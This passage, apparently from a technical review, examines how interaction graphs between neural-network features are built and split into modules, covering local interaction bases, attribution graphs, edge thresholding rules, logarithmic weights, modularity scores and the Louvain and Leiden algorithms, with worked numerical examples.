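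A linear example shows what the rotation achieves. Let $p$ and $q$ be two whitened directions, and let the next layer have the features $2(p+q)$ and $p-q$. Both directions affect both features, giving four edges. $M$ has 5 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are $p+q$ and $p-q$, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. After rescaling, the new features are $2(p+q)$ and $p-q$, so only two edges remain, each joining a feature to its copy in the next layer. In their companion paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that linear networks always reduce to such one-to-one connections. They also show, for an earlier version of the basis that uses effects on the final layer, that an invertible linear change of a layer's activations doesn't change the resulting features, apart from reflections and ties between eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the hidden layers of the LIB, so the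 factor of 10 has no effect.

Nonlinear networks are harder because the Jacobian changes from input to input, but one rotation has to work for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their rotation as an unproven guess at the sparsest one. In transformers, layer normalisation divides every direction by a number that depends on all of them. This would connect every feature to every other, so the researchers make that number a separate node. More fundamentally, the LIB never has more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. This may be why it gave clearer graphs in toy networks than in language models.

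### A suppression that the edge misses

Suppose a target computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2u-v)$, and the dataset has two points, $(u,v)=(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$. At the first point the ReLU is on and the target is 2. The contribution of $u$ is 1 × 2 = 2, and that of $v$ is 0 × (−1) = 0. At the second point the ReLU receives −1, and it is off along the whole path from zero, so both contributions are zero. The root mean square contribution is $\sqrt{(2^2+0^2)/2}\approx 1.41$ for $u$ and 0 for $v$.

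By this measure, $v$ has no influence on the target, yet removing $v$ at the second point raises the target from 0 to 2. Removing $u$ lowers the target from 2 to 0 at the first point and changes nothing at the second. Averaged in the same way, removing either feature changes the target by 1.41, so edges based on removal would give the two features equal weight.

The contributions at the second point correctly add up to the target's value, which is zero. But they divide up only this actual value, so they can miss the effect of a suppressor, which depends on what the value would have been without it. A graph built from such contributions can therefore leave a suppressor out of the module it switches off.

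The LIB doesn't fix this. Centring removes $u$, which is constant, and replaces $v$ with its deviation from its mean of 1.5. The edge from $v$ is now 1.06, but all of it comes from the first point, where a low $v$ leaves the target high. At the second point, where the suppression happens, $v$ still contributes zero.

### Attribution graphs for single prompts

Another way to deal with nonlinearity is to hold much of it fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) draw a separate attribution graph for each prompt. They take their features from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore replace the block's neurons, and one feature's effect on a later one no longer has to pass through the original nonlinearity.

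Two nonlinear parts of the transformer remain between features: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each other position, and the denominators of the normalisation layers. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at their values on the prompt. With everything between two features now linear, the edge is an activation times a weight. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it, for transcoders that each replace one block, as

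$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen network carries a signal from the source to the target. The weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before its nonlinearity.

Each node in the graph represents an active feature at a particular token position, a prompt token, a possible output, or an "error node" for what the transcoders fail to predict. Even though the graph includes only active features, a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph and then group related nodes. They usually do the grouping by hand, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates it.

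*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example of such a graph. When the 14-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen-3 continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the graph contains features for "accountant" that feed into features for saying "an". This suggests that the model had already settled on the later word. In tests on similar prompts, setting features for the later word to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where the model had failed made it more likely. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", which is more common.

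Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. They took the absolute values of the edges, scaled the edges into each node so that they summed to 1, and added up the strengths of all paths between two features. This influence score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the later feature's activation changed when the earlier feature was removed. Balcells and colleagues found a weaker relation for correlations, although they used a different model and different features. Scaling the incoming edges is another solution to the units problem, but it gives every node the same total incoming weight whether or not the output depends on that node.

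*DifFRACT* (2026) compares attribution with co-activation more directly, in image generators. It intervenes on groups of features to correct a colour prior, a model's tendency to default to a particular colour. On SD3.5-medium, intervening on features chosen from an attribution graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on features chosen by co-activation. It also destroyed the pictured object less often, though it still destroyed about a third of the objects.

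Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph omits the reasons a model attends to a particular token. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it follows "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made the graphs essentially useless. The LIB edges don't have this problem, because their derivatives include a feature's effect on the attention patterns.

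The graphs also describe the transcoders more directly than the network. When the researchers perturbed a feature, the effects one layer later were similar in the transcoders and the network (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

### From single prompts to a global graph

Finding modules of the whole network requires one graph for all prompts, with one node per feature. This graph is made by averaging the single-prompt graphs. It covers far more behaviour than any one of them, but it loses the context in which each edge was active. If feature A activates B only in news text, and B activates C only in computer code, the average graph still contains a path from A through B to C, even though the two edges are never active together. A clustering algorithm may then put all three features in one module.

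An alternative is to start from weights that don't depend on the prompt. For a source $s$ and a target $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define a virtual weight $V_{st}$ as the inner product of the direction that $s$ writes and the direction that $t$ reads. (Their transcoder features write to several layers, so the direction for $s$ is the sum of those it writes at the layers between $s$ and $t$.) The virtual weight includes only the direct route through the residual stream and leaves out what attention carries between positions.

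Virtual weights alone make a poor graph because of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some nonzero weight, and two features that are never active together can have a large one. For a feature that prompts the model to name a game, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight the connections by activity on data, in two versions. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's contribution over the dataset, counting it only where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

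$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st} \qquad\quad V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

With TWERA, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. However, some pairs with tiny virtual weights ranked among the strongest because they were so often active together. TWERA therefore partly measures co-activity and shares some of the weaknesses of correlation. Its size still depends on how the target is scaled, since enlarging the direction that a target reads enlarges $V_{st}$.

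Neither version recovers the missed suppression. If we treat $u$, $v$ and the target in the earlier example as transcoder features, the edge measures compare as follows:

| Edge measure | From $u$ | From $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, root mean square | 1.41 | 0 |
| ERA | 1 | 0 |
| TWERA | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution before the ReLU, root mean square | 2 | 2.12 |
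| Change in target on removal, root mean square | 1.41 | 1.41 |

ERA and TWERA are zero for $v$ because the target is off whenever $v$ is on. The better a feature suppresses its target, the less often the two are active together, so any filter based on co-occurrence will tend to remove the strongest inhibitory edges. Single-prompt graphs also miss these edges because they leave out inactive features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To find it, they had to compare prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

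Measuring contributions before the ReLU registers the suppression, but it also counts contributions that have no effect. Most features in a sparse dictionary are off on most tokens, and pushing such a feature further below zero changes nothing. Another option is to keep the raw virtual weights and restrict the graph to features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition, keeping features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, and could interpret most of the edges. This method doesn't require each pair of features to be active together, but the resulting graph describes only how the model adds.

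## Thresholding and rescaling the edges

Almost every pair of features has some measured interaction, so a graph of correlations or attributions is nearly complete. Most of its edges are weak, but there are so many that they can outweigh the strong ones in total. Suppose a feature has 10 real edges of weight 0.3 each and 990 noise edges of average weight 0.01. The real edges add up to 3 and the noise edges to 9.9. Researchers therefore drop weak edges, shrink them, or do both before looking for modules.

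In *Introduction to correlation networks*, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) review the methods that fields from genetics to finance use to turn correlations into networks. They find no consensus on where to set the cutoff, although results are often sensitive to it. Much of the evidence comes from brain research, where the nodes are brain regions or electrodes and the edges measure how closely their activity varies together.

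### Four rules for dropping edges

A fixed cutoff $\theta$ keeps every edge whose weight is at least $\theta$. The researcher can then leave the surviving weights as they are, set them all to 1, or subtract $\theta$ from each (soft thresholding). Setting them to 1 loses the most information. Soft thresholding avoids a sudden jump in weight at the cutoff.

A single cutoff for the whole graph favours nodes with large edges. Because phi understates links between rare and frequent features, rare features can lose all their edges, and a clustering algorithm then puts each one in a module of its own. A feature with generally large edges keeps most of them and becomes a hub, which can join unrelated groups. Attribution edges have the same problem if the targets' units aren't comparable.

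A cutoff can't reliably separate direct from indirect relations either. Masuda and colleagues give the example of two nodes that both interact with a third but not with each other. If the direct correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 and the indirect one is 0.4, a cutoff of 0.5 removes only the indirect edge. If the direct correlations are 0.3 and 0.4 and the indirect one is 0.2, the same cutoff removes all three edges.

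Thresholding can also create apparent structure. Even independent random data give a correlation graph with many triangles after applying a cutoff and setting the surviving weights to 1. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (2019) shows that thresholded normal data reproduce many properties that researchers associate with complex networks. A fair control for a thresholded graph is therefore random data put through the same thresholding.

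The second rule fixes the density, for example by keeping the strongest 10% of edges. *Combining network topology and information theory to construct representative brain networks* tries densities from 5% to 40% and fixed cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.5, and notes that there is no gold standard for either. For a single graph, fixing the density is another way to choose $\theta$, so isolated and popular nodes remain. In *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022) applied a range of densities to 146 recordings of electrical brain activity. The number of isolated nodes grew as they kept fewer edges, until every graph had at least one.

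A fixed density forces the same number of edges on every graph, which can distort comparisons between them. *Graph Analysis and Modularity of Brain Functional Connectivity Networks* (Bordier, Nicolini and Bifone, 2017) describes this problem for comparisons of patients with healthy people. If the patients' brains have weaker connections overall, equal density lets more noise into their graphs and removes real edges from the healthy people's graphs. The same would happen when comparing a trained network with a shuffled control, which would keep 10% of its edges even if none were real.

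The nearest-neighbour rule keeps each node's edges to its $k$ strongest partners. If an edge has to be in the top $k$ for only one of its two nodes, no node is isolated, even if all its edges are noise, but a feature that is among the top partners of thousands of others gets thousands of edges. Requiring the edge to be in the top $k$ for both nodes limits every node to $k$ edges but can isolate some nodes. The rule also imposes a scale on the modules. If $k$ is 20, each member of a module of five features has only four possible partners inside it, so at least 16 of its 20 strongest partners must be outside.

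*Graph-based data clustering via multiscale community detection* (2019) describes both the fixed cutoff and the nearest-neighbour rule as highly sensitive to their settings. It uses a compromise that connects two nodes if their distance is below $\delta\sqrt{d_k(i)\,d_k(j)}$, where $d_k(i)$ is the distance from node $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and $\delta$ controls the number of edges. This lets nodes with no close neighbours connect over longer distances. *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction* (2011) found that spectral clustering of the same data gives systematically different groups on a nearest-neighbour graph than on a fixed-cutoff graph, even when the data have clear clusters.

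The last rule is statistical and keeps an edge only if chance is unlikely to have produced it. The researcher can estimate chance by shuffling, as in the graph of GemmaScope latents, or from a formula. One formula that Masuda and colleagues describe gives each pair its own cutoff,

$$\theta_{ij} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{ij}\,\log N}{L}}$$

where $N$ is the number of features, $L$ the number of samples, $c$ a constant and $\mathrm{Var}_{ij}$ an estimate of how noisy the pair's covariance is. Bielczyk, Walocha and colleagues (2018), in *Thresholding functional connectomes by means of mixture modeling*, instead model the edge weights as a mixture of noise and signal.

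This rule can let too many edges into a large feature graph. The GPT-2 graph of Balcells and colleagues had over six billion pairs, so a test that wrongly passes one pair in a thousand would add about six million false edges. The number of tokens also matters. With 10 million tokens, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, so even a correlation of 0.001 counts as significant. Given enough data, nearly every pair passes and the graph is almost complete again. The test also tends to give frequent features more edges, because a 10% increase in joint firing is much easier to detect between two frequent features than between two rare ones.

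The disparity filter is a statistical rule that compares each edge with the other edges of the same node. If a node divided its total weight among its $k$ edges at random, a given edge would receive at least a share $p$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$. For a node with 101 edges, an edge with 5% of the total has a probability of 0.006 and would usually be kept. A large weight alone is not enough to keep an edge, which limits how many edges remain at nodes with many large ones. However, if a feature has 100 equally strong real edges, none is unusually large for that feature, so each is kept only if it is unusually large for the node at the other end.

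### How the cutoff changes the modules

Bordier and colleagues tested how the cutoff affects the detection of known modules. They built artificial networks of 600 nodes with planted modules of 5 to 50 nodes, generated noisy activity for groups of simulated people, and ran three community-detection methods on the resulting correlations. As they raised the cutoff, the detected modules first matched the planted ones better, because noise edges disappeared, and then worse, because real edges disappeared too. The match was best near the percolation threshold, the highest cutoff at which the largest connected part of the graph stays connected.

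They then varied the cutoff on a real graph of 638 brain regions, averaged over 27 volunteers. Below the percolation threshold, the largest module combined sensorimotor, auditory, and visual areas. At the threshold, it split into separate sensorimotor and visual modules. At a higher cutoff, some regions left the sensorimotor module and merged with others from the temporal lobe. Raising the cutoff can therefore regroup nodes as well as divide modules more finely. Nobody knows the correct modules of a real brain, so the experiment can't show which division was right.

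Adamovich and colleagues found similar instability in the participation coefficient, which measures how evenly a node's edges are spread across modules. A person's score at one density didn't predict their score at another.

*Resilience of human brain functional coactivation networks under thresholding* (2014) removed the strongest edges first and reports the same four main modules over a wide range of thresholds, followed by a sudden breakdown. The modules survived when only edges below 0.05 remained, and broke down at 0.03. Weak edges alone can therefore carry a graph's modular structure, which is a reason to be careful about treating them as noise.

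The percolation threshold may not suit feature graphs. A dictionary with many rare latents will lose some of its nodes at almost any cutoff, so the graph may have no clear point at which it starts to break apart.

### A cutoff based on performance

In a neural network, an experimenter can delete any edge and check whether the network still performs its task, which brain researchers cannot do. Bushnaq and colleagues used this check to set the cutoff for their LIB graphs.

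Deleting an edge is harder than deleting a feature, because the feature's other edges have to stay. To remove the edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$, Bushnaq and colleagues compute the next layer twice. In the first pass they set $j$ to zero and save only the value of $i$. In the second they leave $j$ unchanged and save the values of all the other features in that layer. They then combine the saved values and pass them through the rest of the network. Since LIB features are centred, setting one to zero means replacing it with its average over the dataset.

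For an example without centring, take $u=1$ and $v=3$, and suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2u-v)=0$ and $u+v=4$. To remove the edge from $v$ to the first target, we run the layer again with $v$ set to zero, which gives 2 and 1. We keep the 2 for the first target and use the 4 from the normal pass for the second, so the rest of the network receives 2 and 4. Removing many edges at once requires a separate pass for each distinct set of deleted inputs.

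Bushnaq and colleagues sort the edges between two layers by size and remove as many as they can, starting with the smallest, while the network still meets a chosen standard of performance. They find the stopping point by bisection. They first test the network without the smaller half of the edges. If it still meets the standard, they try removing three quarters, and otherwise one quarter. Each test halves the remaining range, so 3,600 edges take about 12 tests. The smallest remaining edge sets the cutoff $\epsilon$.

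The standard was 99.9% accuracy for small transformers trained on modular addition, and an accuracy drop of at most 0.1 percentage points for small image classifiers. For language models it was an increase of at most 0.1 in the training loss, which Bushnaq and colleagues call relatively large and arbitrary. The method therefore still depends on a free choice of how much performance to give up, but that is easier to interpret than a correlation of 0.2.

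Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes larger edges are more important. If an essential edge is small, the search stops there and keeps every larger edge, even unnecessary ones. The edge from $v$ to the first target could be both essential and small, since integrated gradients can understate the effect of a suppressor.

Bisection also assumes that removing more edges never improves performance, but removing parts of a modular-addition network can improve its performance. Ablation can also put the network into states that never occur on real data. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this risk because the technique is common and seems to work.

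### Logarithmic weights

Before clustering, Bushnaq and colleagues replace each edge weight $E$ with

$$\mathcal{E} = \log(E/\epsilon)$$

An edge exactly at the cutoff gets a weight of zero, and smaller edges would get negative weights, so they must be removed. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, edges of 0.1 and 1 get weights of 2.3 and 4.6, so a tenfold difference becomes a twofold one. Lowering $\epsilon$ raises all the weights and shrinks the ratios between them. At 0.0001, the same two edges get 6.9 and 9.2, a ratio of about 1.3. Setting $\epsilon$ low enough to keep a single small but essential edge can therefore make weights across the whole graph more similar.

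The logarithm comes from the argument that training favours networks with more free directions. Suppose one module passes a value $v$ to another through a link of strength $w$. A parameter change inside the first module may be free without the link, but if it alters $v$, the link makes it affect the second module as well. The link therefore constrains the first module, and the penalty for the link is the amount of freedom it removes.

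In their companion paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues treat two parameter settings as the same function if the mean squared difference between their outputs is below a loss cutoff, here called $\tau$. In simplified form, the derivation has three steps:

1. If $v$ shifts by $\Delta$, the second module's input shifts by $w\Delta$, and for small shifts the loss rises in proportion to $w^2\Delta^2$. Taking the constant of proportionality as 1, the loss stays below $\tau$ only if $|\Delta| < \sqrt{\tau}/w$.
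2. Suppose that $v$ could otherwise shift by up to about 1. The link leaves only a fraction $\sqrt{\tau}/w$ of that range. If $w$ is $\sqrt{\tau}$ or less, the link costs nothing and counts as absent.
3. Independent constraints multiply these fractions, so the logarithms add. The cost of a link is proportional to $\log(w/\sqrt{\tau})$.

If a link of strength 1 removes $\tilde\gamma$ free directions, a link of strength $w$ removes

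$$\gamma = \tilde\gamma\,\frac{\log(w/\sqrt{\tau})}{\log(1/\sqrt{\tau})} = \tilde\gamma\left(1-\frac{2\log w}{\log\tau}\right)$$

With a loss cutoff of $10^{-6}$, a link counts as absent at 0.001 or below. A link of 0.01 leaves a tenth of the range, so two of them leave a hundredth, and so does a single link of 0.1. The two weak links therefore cost as much as the strong one, although their raw strengths add up to only 0.02. This equality holds only at that cutoff, as the costs in base-10 logarithms show:

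| Loss cutoff $\tau$ | Link absent at or below | Cost of two links of 0.01 | Cost of one link of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 2 | 2 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 | 4 | 3 |

The choice of $\tau$ can thus change which of two networks seems more modular. Bushnaq and colleagues call this choice an open problem. For networks trained several times on the same task, they suggest a cutoff close to the variation between runs.

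The derivation assumes that the constraints are independent and that constraints of equal strength remove similar numbers of free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that real constraints are rarely fully independent, and offer the formula as a rough starting guess. For example, if two links carry nearly the same value, the second removes few additional free directions. The derivation also treats the links as fixed, so it leaves out any free directions that involve changing them.

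The logarithm also doesn't follow directly from the paper's definition of the effective number of parameters, which is based on how fast the volume of acceptable settings shrinks as $\tau$ falls. In the example with one link, that rate is the same for every fixed $w$ above $\sqrt{\tau}$ and zero for every $w$ below it, so the definition alone would give links a weight of one or zero. The logarithm instead measures the total volume lost, which is a reasonable way to weight links.

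Applying the formula to an interaction graph involves more approximations. Attributions replace link strengths, and the $\epsilon$ from the ablation search replaces $\sqrt{\tau}$. The theory also counts the values that pass between modules, while the graph counts edges, so one feature that affects ten features in another module is one constraint in the theory but ten edges in the graph. Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer to count the nodes whose removal disconnects two modules, but this takes too much computation, and they describe their edge-based analysis as a first proof of concept.

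The theory suggests looking for the division with the smallest sum of logarithmic weights between modules. Putting the whole network into one module makes that sum zero, so a useful score must also account for how much edge weight would fall inside the modules by chance.

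## The modularity score and how it is maximised

The usual score with such a correction is modularity, written $Q$. Newman and Girvan proposed it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* to judge the output of their algorithms, which always divided a network into communities, even if its connections were completely random. Many later algorithms search directly for the division with the highest $Q$.

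### What Q measures

For a division of a graph into modules $c$,

$$Q=\sum_c\left(e_c-a_c^2\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the share of the graph's total edge weight inside module $c$. Every edge has two ends, and $a_c$ is the share of all edge ends, counted by weight, attached to nodes in $c$.

The term $a_c^2$ comes from a null model, a random graph used for comparison. Suppose we cut every edge in half and rejoin the halves at random. A given half and its new partner each belong to module $c$ with probability $a_c$, so we expect a share $a_c^2$ of the edge weight to fall inside the module. This random graph, called the configuration model, keeps each node's strength (the total weight of its edges), so a module can't score well just because its nodes have strong edges.

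We can also write $Q$ in terms of pairs of nodes. If $w_{ij}$ is the edge weight between $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the strength of $i$ and $m$ is the total edge weight, then

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for two nodes in the same module and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, which is why it is divided by $2m$.

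For example, suppose a graph has features $a_1$ and $a_2$ in one layer and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the next. The edges $a_1$–$b_1$ and $a_2$–$b_2$ have weight 4, and the edges $a_1$–$b_2$ and $a_2$–$b_1$ have weight 1. The obvious modules are $\{a_1,b_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_2\}$. They contain 8 of the 10 units of edge weight, and each has half of the edge ends, so $Q = 0.8 - (0.25+0.25) = 0.3$. Putting all four features into one module gives $Q = 1-1 = 0$.

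If we apply a cutoff that removes the cross edges, the same two modules score $1-0.5=0.5$. The network hasn't changed, so two scores are comparable only if the researchers thresholded both graphs in the same way. With logarithmic weights, the score also depends on the cutoff $\epsilon$. At cutoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the two modules score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.12.

The number of modules also limits $Q$, which can't exceed $1-1/c$ for $c$ modules. The highest possible score is therefore 0.5 for two modules and 0.9 for ten. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. If the groups had equal shares of the edge weight, the mean n-cut of Filan and colleagues' digit networks would correspond to a $Q$ of about 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the shuffled copies.

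The division with the highest score isn't always the right one. Newman and Girvan tested their algorithms on friendships in a karate club that later split in two after a dispute. One version assigned all 34 members to the correct faction, but a division into four groups had a higher $Q$ than the real split.

### Graphs with layers

Newman and Girvan's null model allows an edge between any two nodes. In the example, the expected edge weight between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is $5\times5/20=1.25$, although features in the same layer can't have an attribution edge. Every same-layer pair in a module therefore lowers the score.

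*Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) corrected this for graphs with two kinds of node and edges only between kinds. In its null model, the expected weight is zero between nodes of the same kind and $k_id_j/m$ between nodes of different kinds, where $k_i$ and $d_j$ are the strengths of the two nodes. If a module has a share $x$ of the edge ends in the lower layer and $y$ of those in the upper layer, Barber's score subtracts $xy$ for that module, while the standard score subtracts $(x+y)^2/4$. These are equal if $x=y$, as in the obvious division of the example. Otherwise the standard score is lower by $(x-y)^2/4$ for each module.

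The difference is more serious in deep networks. A 12-layer graph might consist of two separate chains, each with one feature per layer and equal edges. The chains share no edges, so they are the natural modules, and they score 0.5. Splitting both chains in the middle leaves only 2 of the 22 edges between modules, but it creates four modules, each with a quarter of the edge ends, and the score rises to $0.91-0.25=0.66$. If we instead apply Barber's null model to each pair of adjacent layers and add up the results, the whole chains score 0.5 and the split ones score 0.45.

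*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* found this kind of fragmentation in small networks trained to navigate grids. Few of the modules detected with the standard score ran through the full depth of the network, although plots of the connections showed modules that did. Input features connected to many neurons also produced dense areas that the algorithm identified as modules spanning a single layer of weights. The researchers added a second stage that merges adjacent modules whenever this improves a combination of isolation (the share of a module's edge weight that stays inside it) and agreement with modules found from correlations between activations. Merging raised isolation by 17% and agreement by 34% on average, though some improvement was inevitable because the procedure selects for both measures.

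Bushnaq and colleagues print a different formula for their LIB graphs. It sums only over pairs in adjacent layers and counts each pair once, but still divides by $2m$ in both places:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\mathcal{E}^{\,l+1,l}_{ij}-\frac{k_i^{l+1}k_j^{l}}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i^{l+1},c_j^{l})$$

The three formulas give these scores for the example:

| Division | Standard $Q$ | Barber | Printed LIB formula |
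|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $\{a_1,b_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_2\}$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| $\{a_1,a_2\}$ and $\{b_1,b_2\}$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Four separate nodes | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For two layers, the printed formula is half of Barber's score, except that the chance term is halved a second time, so it favours large modules. Splitting a graph into two equal halves raises the standard score if more than 50% of the edge weight stays inside the halves, but the printed score rises only above 75%. If the edges between the halves had weight 2, 67% of the weight would stay inside, and only the standard score would favour the split.

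The modules Bushnaq and colleagues report aren't necessarily too large, because their software may have maximised the standard score, which would make the formula only a misprint. The guide to their released code, *rib (LIB)*, covers training, graph building and ablation but doesn't state which score the clustering maximised. Someone would have to check the clustering code before drawing any conclusion about the results.

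### Correlations as edge weights

The standard null model also fits correlations badly. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what it implies when the edge weights are Pearson correlations, including each feature's correlation of 1 with itself. Suppose every feature has variance 1, and let $X_{\text{tot}}$ be the sum of all the features. The strength of feature $i$ is then its covariance with $X_{\text{tot}}$, and $2m$ is the variance of $X_{\text{tot}}$, so

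$$\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}=\mathrm{Corr}(X_i,X_{\text{tot}})\;\mathrm{Corr}(X_j,X_{\text{tot}})$$

If the features were independent, the expected correlation would be zero for every pair, but this product is generally not zero, and it is larger for features in large modules. Suppose 90 features are perfectly correlated with each other, another 10 are too, and the two groups are unrelated. The expected correlation is $90^2/8200=0.99$ for a pair in the large group and $10^2/8200=0.01$ for a pair in the small one. A pair in the large group with a correlation of 0.95 would therefore count against keeping its two features together. If all modules have the same size, the expected value is the same for every pair and the bias disappears.

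MacMahon and Garlaschelli instead estimate the noise directly. A correlation matrix computed from $T$ samples of $N$ independent variables has eigenvalues between $(1-\sqrt{N/T})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{N/T})^2$. They discard the components of the matrix whose eigenvalues are no larger than the upper limit. They can also discard the component with the largest eigenvalue, which represents a factor common to all the variables. In daily returns for 445 US stocks, noise alone would give eigenvalues up to about 2, but the largest was about 175 because most stocks rise and fall with the market. The modules are then groups of variables whose remaining correlations have a positive sum.

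For a dictionary of 24,576 latents and 10 million tokens, the noise range would be 0.90 to 1.10. Nearby tokens in a text aren't independent, so the real range is probably wider.

Whether to remove the common factor can affect the result. Masuda and colleagues point out that if the null model is independence and all the correlations are positive, every pair placed in the same module adds to the score. The best division is then a single module. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested several null models, in part by applying them to matrices that match only the node strengths of real data. It rejected two of them, including one that gave significant communities in all of these matrices. With another null model, none of the five real datasets had significant communities. A claim that correlated features form modules can therefore depend on the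 choice of null model.

### Signs and directions

Attributions can be negative, and negative weights can make $Q$ meaningless. If the cross edges in the example had weight −4, the total edge weight would be zero and $Q$ would be undefined. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by using root mean squares, which are never negative. Lange and colleagues take absolute values. A feature that strongly suppresses another is then as likely to share a module with it as one that strongly activates it.

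Another option is a version of modularity for signed graphs, which typically puts features that suppress each other in different modules. This version suits correlations better than attributions. For example, it would tend to separate the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the features that suppress them, although both are part of the same mechanism.

Standard $Q$ also ignores direction, since a node's strength combines its incoming and outgoing edges. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes how to separate them by replacing each node with two copies, one for its outgoing edges and one for its incoming edges, and using a two-layer score such as Barber's. A feature can then belong to one module as a target and to another as a source. This null model still expects edges between layers that aren't adjacent, so it doesn't fix the fragmented chains.

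### Louvain and Leiden

Even a graph of 20 nodes can be divided into modules in more than 51 trillion ways. Maximising $Q$ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds the best division of every graph in a reasonable time. *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) proves the same for Barber's score. Researchers therefore use fast algorithms that find good divisions but don't guarantee the best one.

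The Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own module and repeats two steps:

1. **Moving.** Visit the nodes in turn and move each to the module that raises $Q$ the most, if any does. Continue until no single move helps.
2. **Merging into a smaller graph.** Turn each module into one node, add up the edges between modules, and return to the first step.

Merging two modules $r$ and $s$ with edge weight $w_{rs}$ between them changes the score by

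$$\Delta Q=\frac{w_{rs}}{m}-2a_ra_s$$

In the example, each node has a quarter of the edge ends. Moving $a_1$ into $b_1$'s module changes $Q$ by $0.4-0.125=0.275$, while moving it into $b_2$'s module would change $Q$ by $0.1-0.125=-0.025$. So $a_1$ joins $b_1$, and $a_2$ then joins $b_2$ for another 0.275. In the smaller graph, the total weight between the two modules is 2. Merging them would change $Q$ by $0.2-0.5=-0.3$, so the algorithm stops at $Q=0.3$.

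*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) showed that Louvain can produce modules whose parts aren't connected to each other. Suppose a single bridge node joins two groups in a module, and the algorithm later moves that node to another module. The two groups are then disconnected, but they may stay in the same module because moving any one of their nodes wouldn't raise the score. The second step then turns the module into a single node, which the algorithm can't split. In the paper's experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Running the algorithm again from its own result raised the score but made this problem worse. In a feature graph, such a module would combine groups that have no direct interaction, and ablating it would remove both at once.

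The Leiden algorithm, which Traag and colleagues propose as a replacement, adds a step between the two:

1. **Moving.** This works as in Louvain, except that after the first round the algorithm revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved.
2. **Refinement.** Within each module, start again from single nodes and merge them into smaller groups. A node may join a group only if both are well connected to the rest of the module. The algorithm chooses at random among the merges that raise the score, with larger gains more likely.
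3. **Merging into a smaller graph.** Turn each of the smaller groups into a node, but begin the next round with the groups in their original modules. A group that turns out to belong elsewhere can now move as a whole.

Traag and colleagues prove that every module is connected after each full pass of the Leiden algorithm. If we run Leiden repeatedly, starting each time from the previous result, it reaches a division in which moving any part of a module elsewhere would not raise the score, though a completely different division might still score higher. On a network of 317,080 nodes from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, the best of ten Leiden runs scored 0.839 and the best of ten Louvain runs scored 0.826.

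### The resolution limit

Maximising $Q$ can merge modules that are clearly separate. From the formula for $\Delta Q$, merging two modules with total strengths $K_r$ and $K_s$ raises the score whenever

$$w_{rs}>\frac{K_rK_s}{2m}$$

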